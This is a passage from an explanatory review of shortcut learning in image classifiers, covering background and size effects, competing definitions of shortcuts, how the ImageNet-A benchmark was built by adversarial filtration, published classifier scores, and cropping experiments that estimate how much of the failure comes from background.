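But the evidence for photographs is indirect. Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a network with one hidden layer, small random starting weights and an artificial dataset with one simple feature, one slightly more complex feature and noise. Applying the result to backgrounds also requires assuming that backgrounds are simpler than objects, which Shah and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. This may well be true of a cow in a green field, but it is less obviously true of a kettle in a cluttered kitchen.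 Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

Learning a simple feature first doesn't always stop a network from relying on other features later. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, using colored digits whose color served as a shortcut. The networks learned the color quickly, but the digit became the dominant feature later in training.

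#### Larger features

Background also tends to cover more of the picture than the object. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They tested the effect of size by drawing a circle and a square on each picture. The color of each shape predicted the label, so neither cue was more complex than the other. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. If the size difference was large enough, it did so even when the larger shape was less predictive.

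In the theory, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) relies more on the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. Here $a$ is the factor by which a feature is amplified in the input, and $\mu$ is the distance from the feature's class average to the decision boundary, which is larger for more predictive features. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. The network will rely more on the less predictive feature if it is amplified, relative to the other, by slightly more than the ratio of these distances, about 1.24. A linear network doesn't have this bias. The derivation assumes a very wide network and closely clustered data and uses an approximation to the ReLU network, so 1.24 shouldn't be applied to a ResNet.

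#### Nagarajan's easy tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier would still use the background if the task gave it no good reason to. They required the following:

- The object feature predicts the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Object and background are independent given the class.
- The background takes only two values in training.
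- The classifier receives object and background as separate inputs.

Most of their theory concerns linear classifiers, for which the object is also a simple feature.

It is surprisingly hard to make a classifier fail under these conditions. The simplest version has only four kinds of example, cows and camels each on pasture or sand, and the object feature is 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. The max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, does not use the background at all, even if almost all the cows are on pasture.

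Real objects vary more than this, which leads to an effect Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In their experiments on digits and small photographs, fitting more examples required larger weights. They report this as an observation and suspect it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

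Suppose $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ is the size of the weights needed to fit every example by its object alone, and $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ is the size needed for just the few animals on unusual backgrounds. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and learning only enough about the object to correct the minority. If $r = \lVert w_{\min} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ and the background is coded as ±1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

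$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers the score for the correct class by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. If unusual backgrounds are so common that $r$ is close to 1, the upper limit keeps the background weight close to zero.

The other failure, a statistical skew, occurs because training stops after a finite time. It affects even the four-example task that the max-margin classifier solves without the background. Let $a$ be the weight on the object, $b$ the weight on the background, and $p$ the share of animals on their usual background. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one here, the average loss is

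$$e^{-a}\big(p\,e^{-b} + (1-p)\,e^{b}\big).$$

Starting with both weights at zero, gradient descent initially increases the object weight $a$ at a rate of 1 and the background weight $b$ at a rate of $2p-1$, which is 0.9 if $p$ is 0.95. The background weight then levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47$, while the object weight keeps growing logarithmically. After 1,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by step size), $a$ is about 6.1 and $b$ is 24% as large. After a million units, $b$ is still about 11% as large as $a$.

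This classifier gets all four kinds of example right, because 6.1 is larger than 1.47. But suppose a test photograph shows the object unclearly, and its object feature has a fifth of the usual strength. On the wrong background, the score for the correct class is 0.2 × 6.1 − 1.47 ≈ −0.25, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the background had been unrelated to the label in training, $b$ would have stayed at zero and the classifier would have been right. So a misleading background and a weak object feature can together cause an error, even when the object was clear in every training example.

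Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether neural networks show the statistical effect. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repetition doesn't change the geometry, because it adds no new points, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. They conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations through several mechanisms, even in the simplest tasks.

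### What counts as a shortcut?

Researchers don't agree on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues list three approaches. The first, which follows Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails under distribution shift. The second defines it as a feature whose link with the label isn't causal, and so becomes unreliable when the process that produces the data changes. The third, which they attribute to Ilyas and colleagues, defines it as a feature that small adversarial perturbations can disrupt.

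These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. Pasture is a shortcut for "cow" under the first definition if the test includes cows elsewhere, and under the second because a cow moved to a beach is still a cow. It isn't an obvious shortcut under the third, since a small perturbation can't turn a field into a desert. A faint pattern in the cow's coat might be a shortcut under the third definition but not the first two, because it is easy to disrupt but present wherever the cow goes.

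Texture is a shortcut by the first definition but arguably not by the second. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies cats by their fur and may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. This is a failure under changed conditions, so it meets the first definition. But cats have fur because they are cats, so the link is arguably causal.

The first definition also depends on which changes should not matter. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations.

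Li and colleagues propose a definition that compares two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for a given classifier $f$. They consider pairs of images that differ in $\alpha$ but share the same value of $\beta$, and compute

$$S_\alpha = \text{average of } \big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = f(x_j)\} - \mathbb{1}\{y_i = y_j\}\big],$$

where each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation in braces holds and 0 otherwise. $S_\beta$ is the same average over pairs that differ in $\beta$ and agree in $\alpha$. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the size of the bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

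For example, suppose $\alpha$ is the background, $\beta$ is the animal's true species, and a classifier always answers according to the background. Two cows on different backgrounds get different answers although their labels match, so $S_\alpha = -1$. A cow and a camel on the same background get the same answer although their labels differ, so $S_\beta = 1$. The bias is 1, the maximum. For a classifier that always names the species correctly, both averages and the bias are 0. The measure therefore identifies background as a shortcut only for the first classifier, and it doesn't require specifying a changed test set in advance.

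But the definition may be too broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature matches the labels perfectly, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. The classifier's own predictions would count as the shortcut, because the definition allows any property with as many values as there are classes. By this standard, a classifier that makes a few random mistakes on blurred photographs has a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting and from rules that don't work, which is more useful for explaining why a classifier fails on a particular kind of photograph.

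### Is it wrong to use context?

The cow-and-camel calculation also supports an objection to the whole account. If pasture makes "cow" more likely, it is legitimate evidence for a classifier to use. Ignoring it would lower accuracy by five percentage points on photographs like those in the training set.

People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues summarize research in which people reacted faster to objects in an expected context. Xiao and colleagues cite work suggesting that people use context to recognize scenes and objects.

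People don't seem to regard the use of background as a fault in a machine, either. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The background in these images either stayed the same or varied, and a constant background implied that the AI was using it. The average ratings were 55.0 and 53.6 out of 100, not a statistically significant difference, even though an instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity might make the AI less robust. The study is about how people judge explanations, not how they recognize objects, but Müller and Klausing also mention that real train drivers can learn something about danger from the surroundings.

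The usual reply is that classifiers give context too much weight. Geirhos and colleagues summarize research in which missing context affected people's answers much less than those of neural networks. Natural adversarial images often have misleading context, which could be harder to handle than missing context, so the comparison doesn't quite fit them. Still, by definition people label these images easily, so any misleading context in them hasn't stopped people from recognizing the object.

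Hermann and colleagues make the reply precise. They accept that some reliance on a shortcut feature can be optimal, and define shortcut bias as the reliance beyond that of the best possible classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

They applied this idea to Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 lost far more accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds than an optimal classifier would have. Even if context is legitimate evidence, that doesn't justify this extra reliance.

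However, the optimal classifier in that comparison is given the kind of bird, whereas the network has to infer it from the pixels. If the network recognizes birds only 90% of the time, giving more weight to the background may be the best it can do, as with the unclear camels. Some of the measured bias could therefore come from poor recognition of the object.

A classifier that doesn't give less weight to the background when the object is plainly visible is harder to defend. In the collection where half the animals are clear and half are unclear, a classifier that can tell the two kinds apart scores 97% on ordinary photographs and 49.5% when the backgrounds are swapped. One that can't tell them apart has to treat every shape as 94.5% reliable, the average of 99% and 90%. The background is 95% reliable, so its best rule is to follow the background every time. It then scores 95% on ordinary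 photographs and 0% on swapped ones, which is worse than the first classifier on both.

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tended both to get more information from backgrounds and to be less affected when the backgrounds changed. This may be because better models also recognize objects more reliably, and so depend on context only when they need it. A classifier can therefore make good use of context without being easily misled by it. Changing the background while keeping the object the same tests whether a classifier does this.

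## How was ImageNet-A built, and how do classifiers score on it?

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading large numbers of photographs, deleting the ones that ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and choosing 7,500 of the rest by hand. They call the deletion step adversarial filtration and expected it to remove photographs that a classifier can get right using a simple spurious cue, such as grass behind a cow. But it also removes photographs that a classifier gets right by recognizing the object, so the construction alone doesn't show that misleading backgrounds cause the remaining errors.

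### Choosing 200 classes

ImageNet-A covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is much stronger evidence of a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out rare classes (snow leopard), classes whose appearance has changed since 2012 (iPod), very broad ones (spiral) and ones that often serve as a backdrop (valley). They avoided classes that tend to overlap, including "bee" but not "honeycomb" or "bee house". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts 104 artifacts, 77 organisms and 19 other classes.

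*Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, prints two different lists under the same heading. The one that begins with the stingray and the goldfinch fits the description above. The other includes the snow leopard and seems to belong to a different dataset.

For a classifier with 1,000 outputs, the prediction on ImageNet-A is the class with the highest score among the 200 in the dataset, and the other 800 outputs are excluded. The classifier can't mislabel an alligator as an African crocodile, for example, because African crocodile is one of the excluded classes. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

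### Filtering the dragonflies

The photographs came from sites including iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Hendrycks and colleagues relied on users' labels and tags to find candidates for each class. They couldn't simply filter ImageNet's own test photographs, because some classes would have had none left. For the dragonfly class, they report how many photographs remained after each step:

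| Step | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. One was then trained further on only ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The other kept its 1,000 outputs, but its predictions were restricted to those 200 classes. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph (in the usual procedure, the four corners, the center and the mirror images of all five). Hendrycks and colleagues kept a photograph only if all 20 predictions were wrong.

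They also deleted a photograph if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which removes near misses. For example, a network that gives a photograph of a dragonfly 45% for "mantis" and 40% for "dragonfly" is wrong, but a slightly different network might well be right. The remaining photographs have a loss of at least $-\log 0.15 \approx 1.9$ on both networks.

The 11% of dragonfly photographs that survived the filter doesn't measure how often a ResNet-50 misclassifies dragonflies. Some survivors probably have wrong labels or barely show the insect, which makes the figure too high. But the filter also deleted any photograph that either network got right in any of ten attempts, when a classifier normally gets only one, and this makes the figure too low.

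Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were very common among the remaining images. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a wide variety of errors, so they made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. The 1,452 dragonfly images on the shortlist must therefore have received at least 97 different wrong labels, almost half of the 199 available. This variety is useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that common kinds of error make up a smaller share of ImageNet-A than of a classifier's errors in ordinary use, and rare kinds a larger share.

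Graduate students then picked out the photographs that were clear, correctly labeled and of good quality, and that showed only one of the classes. They memorized the class list because many photographs contain objects from several classes, which a casual annotator might miss. They chose 80 dragonflies, about one for every thousand downloads, but with more time they could have chosen hundreds more, so that rate understates how common natural adversarial images are among dragonfly photographs.

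Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest examples, which helps explain why the first scores were so close to zero. Filters in language research usually remove only the easiest examples and keep those of intermediate difficulty.

### Can people label the photographs?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. That is far better than any classifier in their paper, and it supports the claim that the photographs are recognizable. But the students had memorized the class list, so people who haven't might do worse. An error rate of 10% is also about 750 photographs. The students may have mislabeled some of these by accident, but others may have labels too unclear for them to count as natural adversarial images.

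They also measured how much the collection differs from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a trained network computes from each collection's pictures. The FID is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, which come from the same source, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either set.

This confirms a large distribution shift, but it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the filter. Photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr would probably differ somewhat from ImageNet's even without filtering. A comparison with a random sample of the downloaded photographs would have separated the two effects, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report one.

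### ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O, the companion collection, contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, and removed those classes. They kept photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the removed classes, then selected clear ones by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the triceratops, one of the 1,000 classes. The test mixes these photographs with ordinary ones and measures how well low confidence identifies the unfamiliar objects. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% for perfect separation and about 16.7% for random guessing, because one photograph in six is unfamiliar. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, no better than chance, and the best classifier in the paper scored 24.8%.

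### The original scores

Classifiers usually have a top-1 accuracy of at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The table lists some of the ImageNet-A scores, now of historical interest, that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
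| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three kinds of improvement. The first was data augmentation, which means altering the training photographs to make the network less dependent on incidental details. One method repaints them in the textures of artworks, so that texture becomes a less reliable cue. It had greatly improved robustness to synthetic blur and noise, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points, or about ten photographs. Cutout, which hides part of each picture, reached 4.4%. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, reached 6.6%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, reached 7.3%. (Adversarial training, as mentioned earlier, slightly lowered accuracy.)

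"Natural Adversarial Examples" also tested whether more training data improves accuracy on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of labeled scenes, before training on ImageNet-1K gave 1.6% accuracy, which was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs, ten times as many as ImageNet-1K, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%.

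Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the collection and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its top-1 accuracy was below 2%, and the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. So the photographs don't seem to share a simple peculiarity that a network can learn to correct from a few thousand examples. The result is less surprising because the training portion had about 30 photographs per class, and the limit on repeated confusions had spread the errors over many pairs of classes. If a network learned not to mistake a dragonfly for a banana, that might help with few of the test photographs.

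Changing the architecture helped more. Going from 50 to 152 layers raised a ResNet's score from 2.2% to 6.1%. Res2Net, which modifies the ResNet's building blocks to combine patterns of several sizes, scored 14.6% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152, without extra data. DeiT-small, a vision transformer with about as many parameters as the 50-layer Res2Net, scored 19.1%. Part of its advantage may come from its training, which included Mixup. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising way to improve robustness and that more data gave limited gains.

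The conclusion about data was too pessimistic, because it rested on the available public datasets. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) had already tested networks that were first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A, while the largest Instagram-trained ResNeXt scored 61.0%. The Instagram-trained network was also bigger, so data may not explain the whole gap, but no result in the 2021 table comes close to its score. It still scored about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet's validation set.

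#### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

A network may score higher on ImageNet-A simply because it is a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They plot the accuracy of many standard models on shifted photographs against their accuracy on ordinary ones, and fit a trend $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above the trend:

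$$\rho(f) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

On ImageNet-A, the trend is unusually steep for models that are more accurate than a ResNet-50. Each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes goes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. CutMix gained about five points on ImageNet-A. If it also raised ordinary accuracy by about 0.6 points, the trend alone would predict a gain of that size, and there would be no reason to credit CutMix with any special robustness. The same caution applies to the architectures. A jump of ten or twenty points on ImageNet-A looks like a breakthrough, but it can accompany an improvement of one or two points on ordinary photographs. (One or two points is still substantial when a classifier has only about ten points of error left.)

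### Why does ResNet-50 have two scores?

Published scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A range from 0.00% to 2.17%, because "ResNet-50" names an architecture, and networks with that architecture can have different weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says the filter used the version distributed with PyTorch, a popular software library, and warns that versions differ subtly. That version scores zero on ImageNet-A by construction, because the filter removed every image it classified correctly. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a page of scores for a widely used collection of image models, accordingly tells readers to expect 0% from a typical ResNet-50.

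Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, classifying about 163 of the 7,500 photographs correctly. It learned from the same training photographs as the original network but started from different random weights, so it made slightly different errors. Its score is a fairer baseline than 0.00% because the new network had no part in the selection. Comparing a new method with 0.00% would credit it with two points that retraining alone provides.

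### Does the filter exaggerate the weakness?

Choosing images for a test set because one model misclassifies them makes that model look less accurate than it is. The important question is how far this effect extends to other models.

Suppose that every network misclassifies the same five photographs out of every hundred, and that each network also misclassifies a random 10% of the other 95. If the test set consists of the photographs that one network misclassifies, it will contain 14.5 of the hundred on average. A second network will get the five hard ones wrong but 90% of the other 9.5 right, so it will score 59% on the test set. The first network will score 0%, even though both networks have an accuracy of 85.5% on the original hundred.

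If ImageNet-A were like this, the newly trained ResNet-50 would have scored far higher than 2.17%. Under the same assumptions, a score of 2.17% means that only about 2.4% of the photographs were chance errors of the filter, so the 20 attempts and the 15% rule evidently removed nearly all such errors. AlexNet and DenseNet-121, which are built quite differently from ResNet-50, also get about 98% of the photographs wrong, so the photographs are not difficult for ResNet-50 alone.

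The filter may have been harder on ResNets than on other networks. AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs, yet it got about 133 of the ImageNet-A photographs right, while ResNet-18 got only about 86. Similarly, VGG16, an older and less accurate network than ResNet-50, scored 2.6%. These differences would be expected if some of the selected errors were specific to the ResNet family, but they are smaller than one percentage point, so they can't explain a drop from 90% to 2%.

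Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that those less accurate than a ResNet-50 performed close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose very quickly among more accurate models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found a similar pattern, with many classifiers below 80% on ImageNet scoring almost zero and scores rising rapidly above that. Taori and colleagues attribute this bend in the scores to the filtering, which used a ResNet-50 to select the photographs. If the photographs were simply hard, there would be no obvious reason for the bend to occur at that network's accuracy.

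They also compare ImageNet-A with test sets built without using a model to filter the images. Accuracy falls much less on those sets at first, but newer models close the gap slowly. For example, ImageNet-trained models score about 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce ImageNet's original selection process. ImageNet-A's drop of nearly 90 points therefore doesn't make it the harder problem in the long run, and much of that drop depends on which networks were current when Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs.

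Something similar happened with Swag, a filtered test of commonsense reasoning about text. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of filter affects scores. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn and scored all the models on every filtered version. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But almost every model fell several places in the ranking on examples it had helped to filter, and the order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. The filters tended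 to keep examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

These were language tests with a different filtering procedure, so the size of the effects may not carry over to photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also had people check every image, which should have removed many of the doubtful labels. But the changing rankings are a good reason not to read much into small differences on ImageNet-A, such as the one between DenseNet-121 (2.16%) and ResNet-50 (2.17%). Larger gaps are also doubtful if another filter would have reversed them. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure a test's difficulty.

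Transfer therefore shows that many networks share the weakness, but not that their architecture causes it. All the networks in the original table were trained on ImageNet-1K, including the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the shared training data could be the cause. The networks could also fail on the same photographs for a simpler reason, such as the object being small, blurred or partly hidden. Scores alone can't separate these explanations, because a misclassified photograph counts as one error whether the classifier relied on the background or couldn't make out the object.

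## How much of the failure on ImageNet-A comes from background?

Background probably accounts directly for about a fifth of the errors that ResNets and similar networks make on ImageNet-A. This rough estimate comes mainly from experiments in which researchers cropped the photographs, and is lower than early descriptions of the dataset might suggest.

In the 2019 abstract of "Natural Adversarial Examples", Hendrycks and colleagues blamed the failures on classifiers' over-reliance on color, texture and background. The 2021 abstract doesn't contain that sentence, but the body of the paper still lists background among several kinds of failure they noticed while looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs. Networks associated wood with nails, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys.

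The same list includes failures that have little to do with background. Networks mistook thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and confused digital clocks with keyboards and calculators. A classifier confidently labeled one photograph "banana" but labeled it correctly after its colors were changed. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't count how many photographs show each kind of failure, so their examples show that background can mislead a classifier but not how often it does.

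### Where does the network look?

Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They began by comparing the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ImageNet. The ImageNet-A animals often appeared smaller and had more clutter around them. The stingrays in ImageNet were mostly in water, while some of those in ImageNet-A were on the shore or in the air.

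They then used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions that raised the score for a chosen class. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNeXt-50 turns a standard picture into a stack of 7 by 7 grids, each of which records where one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class's score responds to each grid $A_k$ on average, uses the result as a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds up the weighted grids:

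$$M = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big).$$

Li and colleagues made these maps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, of which the network got six right. In about 70% of the errors, the regions highlighted for the predicted label didn't overlap the object. For example, the network labeled a stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, and the map highlighted the area around the animal. It labeled a garter snake "stone wall" because of the stone ground beside it, and it labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench".

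These maps are weak evidence about causes. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels and also depends on pixels well outside that block, so a map can't locate a small object precisely. Li and colleagues also judged the overlap by eye. More importantly, a map of the regions that supported a wrong answer doesn't show what the network would have answered without them. When Li and colleagues mapped the correct label instead, the map often highlighted the object, so the network had picked up some evidence for the right answer.

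The snake and lynx examples also differ from the snow and shovel example. A network that answers "shovel" because it sees snow is taking a shortcut by inferring an absent object from its usual surroundings. But if it answers "stone wall" when the picture is full of stone, it may just have named the wrong thing in the picture.

### Finding the object first

A more direct test is to remove the background and see whether the classifier's answer improves. Li and colleagues did this automatically with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions that might contain an object, resizes each region's features to a common size and classifies each region separately. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with a box around the object. To get one label for a whole picture, they took the label of the box with the highest confidence score. In one photograph the top labels were "ant" at 13%, "breastplate"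 at 6% and "bison" at 6%, so the answer was "ant", which was correct.

With the same input size of 800 by 600 pixels, a ResNeXt-101 scored 7.4% on ImageNet-A as an ordinary classifier and 22.3% as part of the detector. Some of that gain may come from the detector's training, which used the boxes and covered only the 200 ImageNet-A classes. The test of EfficientNet-B7 avoids this problem because that model was not retrained. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train a detector around it, so they used the ResNeXt detector to propose 20 regions per picture, ran the unchanged EfficientNet on each, and kept its most confident answer. EfficientNet's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%.

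They also had ten volunteers draw a rectangle around the object in each photograph. They then ran the classifiers on only the contents of the rectangle, resized to fill the input. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the net reduction in errors from cropping by hand.

| Network | Whole photograph | With detector | Cropped by hand | Errors removed by cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
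| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | not tested | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 22.2% | 38.0% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 27% |

(SE stands for squeeze-and-excitation, an added block that lets a network strengthen or weaken its features depending on the picture. It helped the ResNeXt-101 as a classifier but not as part of a detector. Li and colleagues suggest that both techniques reduce the influence of the background, so that combining them adds little.)

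These are large gains for such a simple change, and they show that the surroundings matter, but most of the errors remain. In Li and colleagues' heatmaps for ResNeXt-50, the highlighted regions missed the object in about 70% of the network's errors. Showing the network only the object removed just 26% of its errors. In many cases, then, the network was responding to the background but would also have failed to recognize the object alone.

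### Background or size?

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object because the crop is stretched to fill the input. A fox 56 pixels wide in the original input becomes 224 pixels wide. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 crops at roughly the object's original size. The network only worked with certain input sizes, so they sorted the photographs by the object's longer side and used the smallest size that fit the object. They later repeated the test with the width and height of every input doubled.

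| Object's longer side, as a share of the picture | Photographs | Accuracy near original size | Accuracy at double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| Less than 1/16 | 118 | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.9% | 27.0% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.9% on the crops near their original size and 25.2% when every crop filled the standard input. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the rise from 0% to 16.9% mainly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.2% to enlarging the object. By this reckoning, removing the background accounts for two-thirds of the total gain.

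The most serious problem with this split is that ResNet-50 started from zero by construction, so almost any change to the photographs would raise its score. Retraining alone brought a ResNet-50 to 2.2%, and Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 3.9% after some further training on larger inputs. So perhaps two to four of the 16.9 points have nothing to do with background.

But selection can't explain most of the total gain. ResNeXt-50 wasn't used in the filtering, and cropping raised its score by 24.6 points, almost as much as it raised ResNet-50's. ResNeXt-101 gained 29.0 points. These results are better evidence that cropping helps, but Li and colleagues didn't repeat the size-controlled test on either network.

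The size control is also imperfect. An object 60 pixels wide went into a 112-pixel input, so many objects still became larger, some nearly twice as large, which exaggerates the effect of the background. But the smallest crops were only 14 pixels wide, and a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel pictures may handle such inputs badly even when they contain only the object. That would make the effect of the background look smaller than it is.

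An object's size in the frame can matter even if the background contains no misleading cue. A ResNet averages its final features over the whole 7 by 7 grid before it computes the class scores. Suppose a stingray covers three of the 49 cells, and each of them contributes 10 to the score for "stingray". If each of the other 46 cells contributes 1 to the score for "volcano", the averages are 30/49 ≈ 0.61 for "stingray" and 46/49 ≈ 0.94 for "volcano". The network therefore predicts "volcano", even though each stingray cell contributes ten times as much to its class as each background cell does.

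Enlarging the whole photograph doesn't solve this problem, because the stingray still covers the same share of the grid. This may be why larger inputs raised ResNeXt-101's score only from 5.9% to 7.4%, while cropping raised it to 34.8%. Some of what Li and colleagues count as interference from the background could therefore be dilution.

The photographs with large objects show the limits of both explanations. In 2,140 photographs (29% of the total), the object already spanned more than half the picture. ResNet-50 still got 88% of these wrong after cropping, and doubling the input size barely helped. The difficulty here seems to lie mostly in the object itself.

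### Zooming in on the center

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that a classifier can become much more accurate on ImageNet-A without anyone marking where the object is. The standard procedure resizes a photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. For a square photograph, this keeps 77% of the area. If the shorter side is 448 pixels instead, the same crop keeps only the central 25%. Enlarging and center-cropping the photographs in this way raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%.

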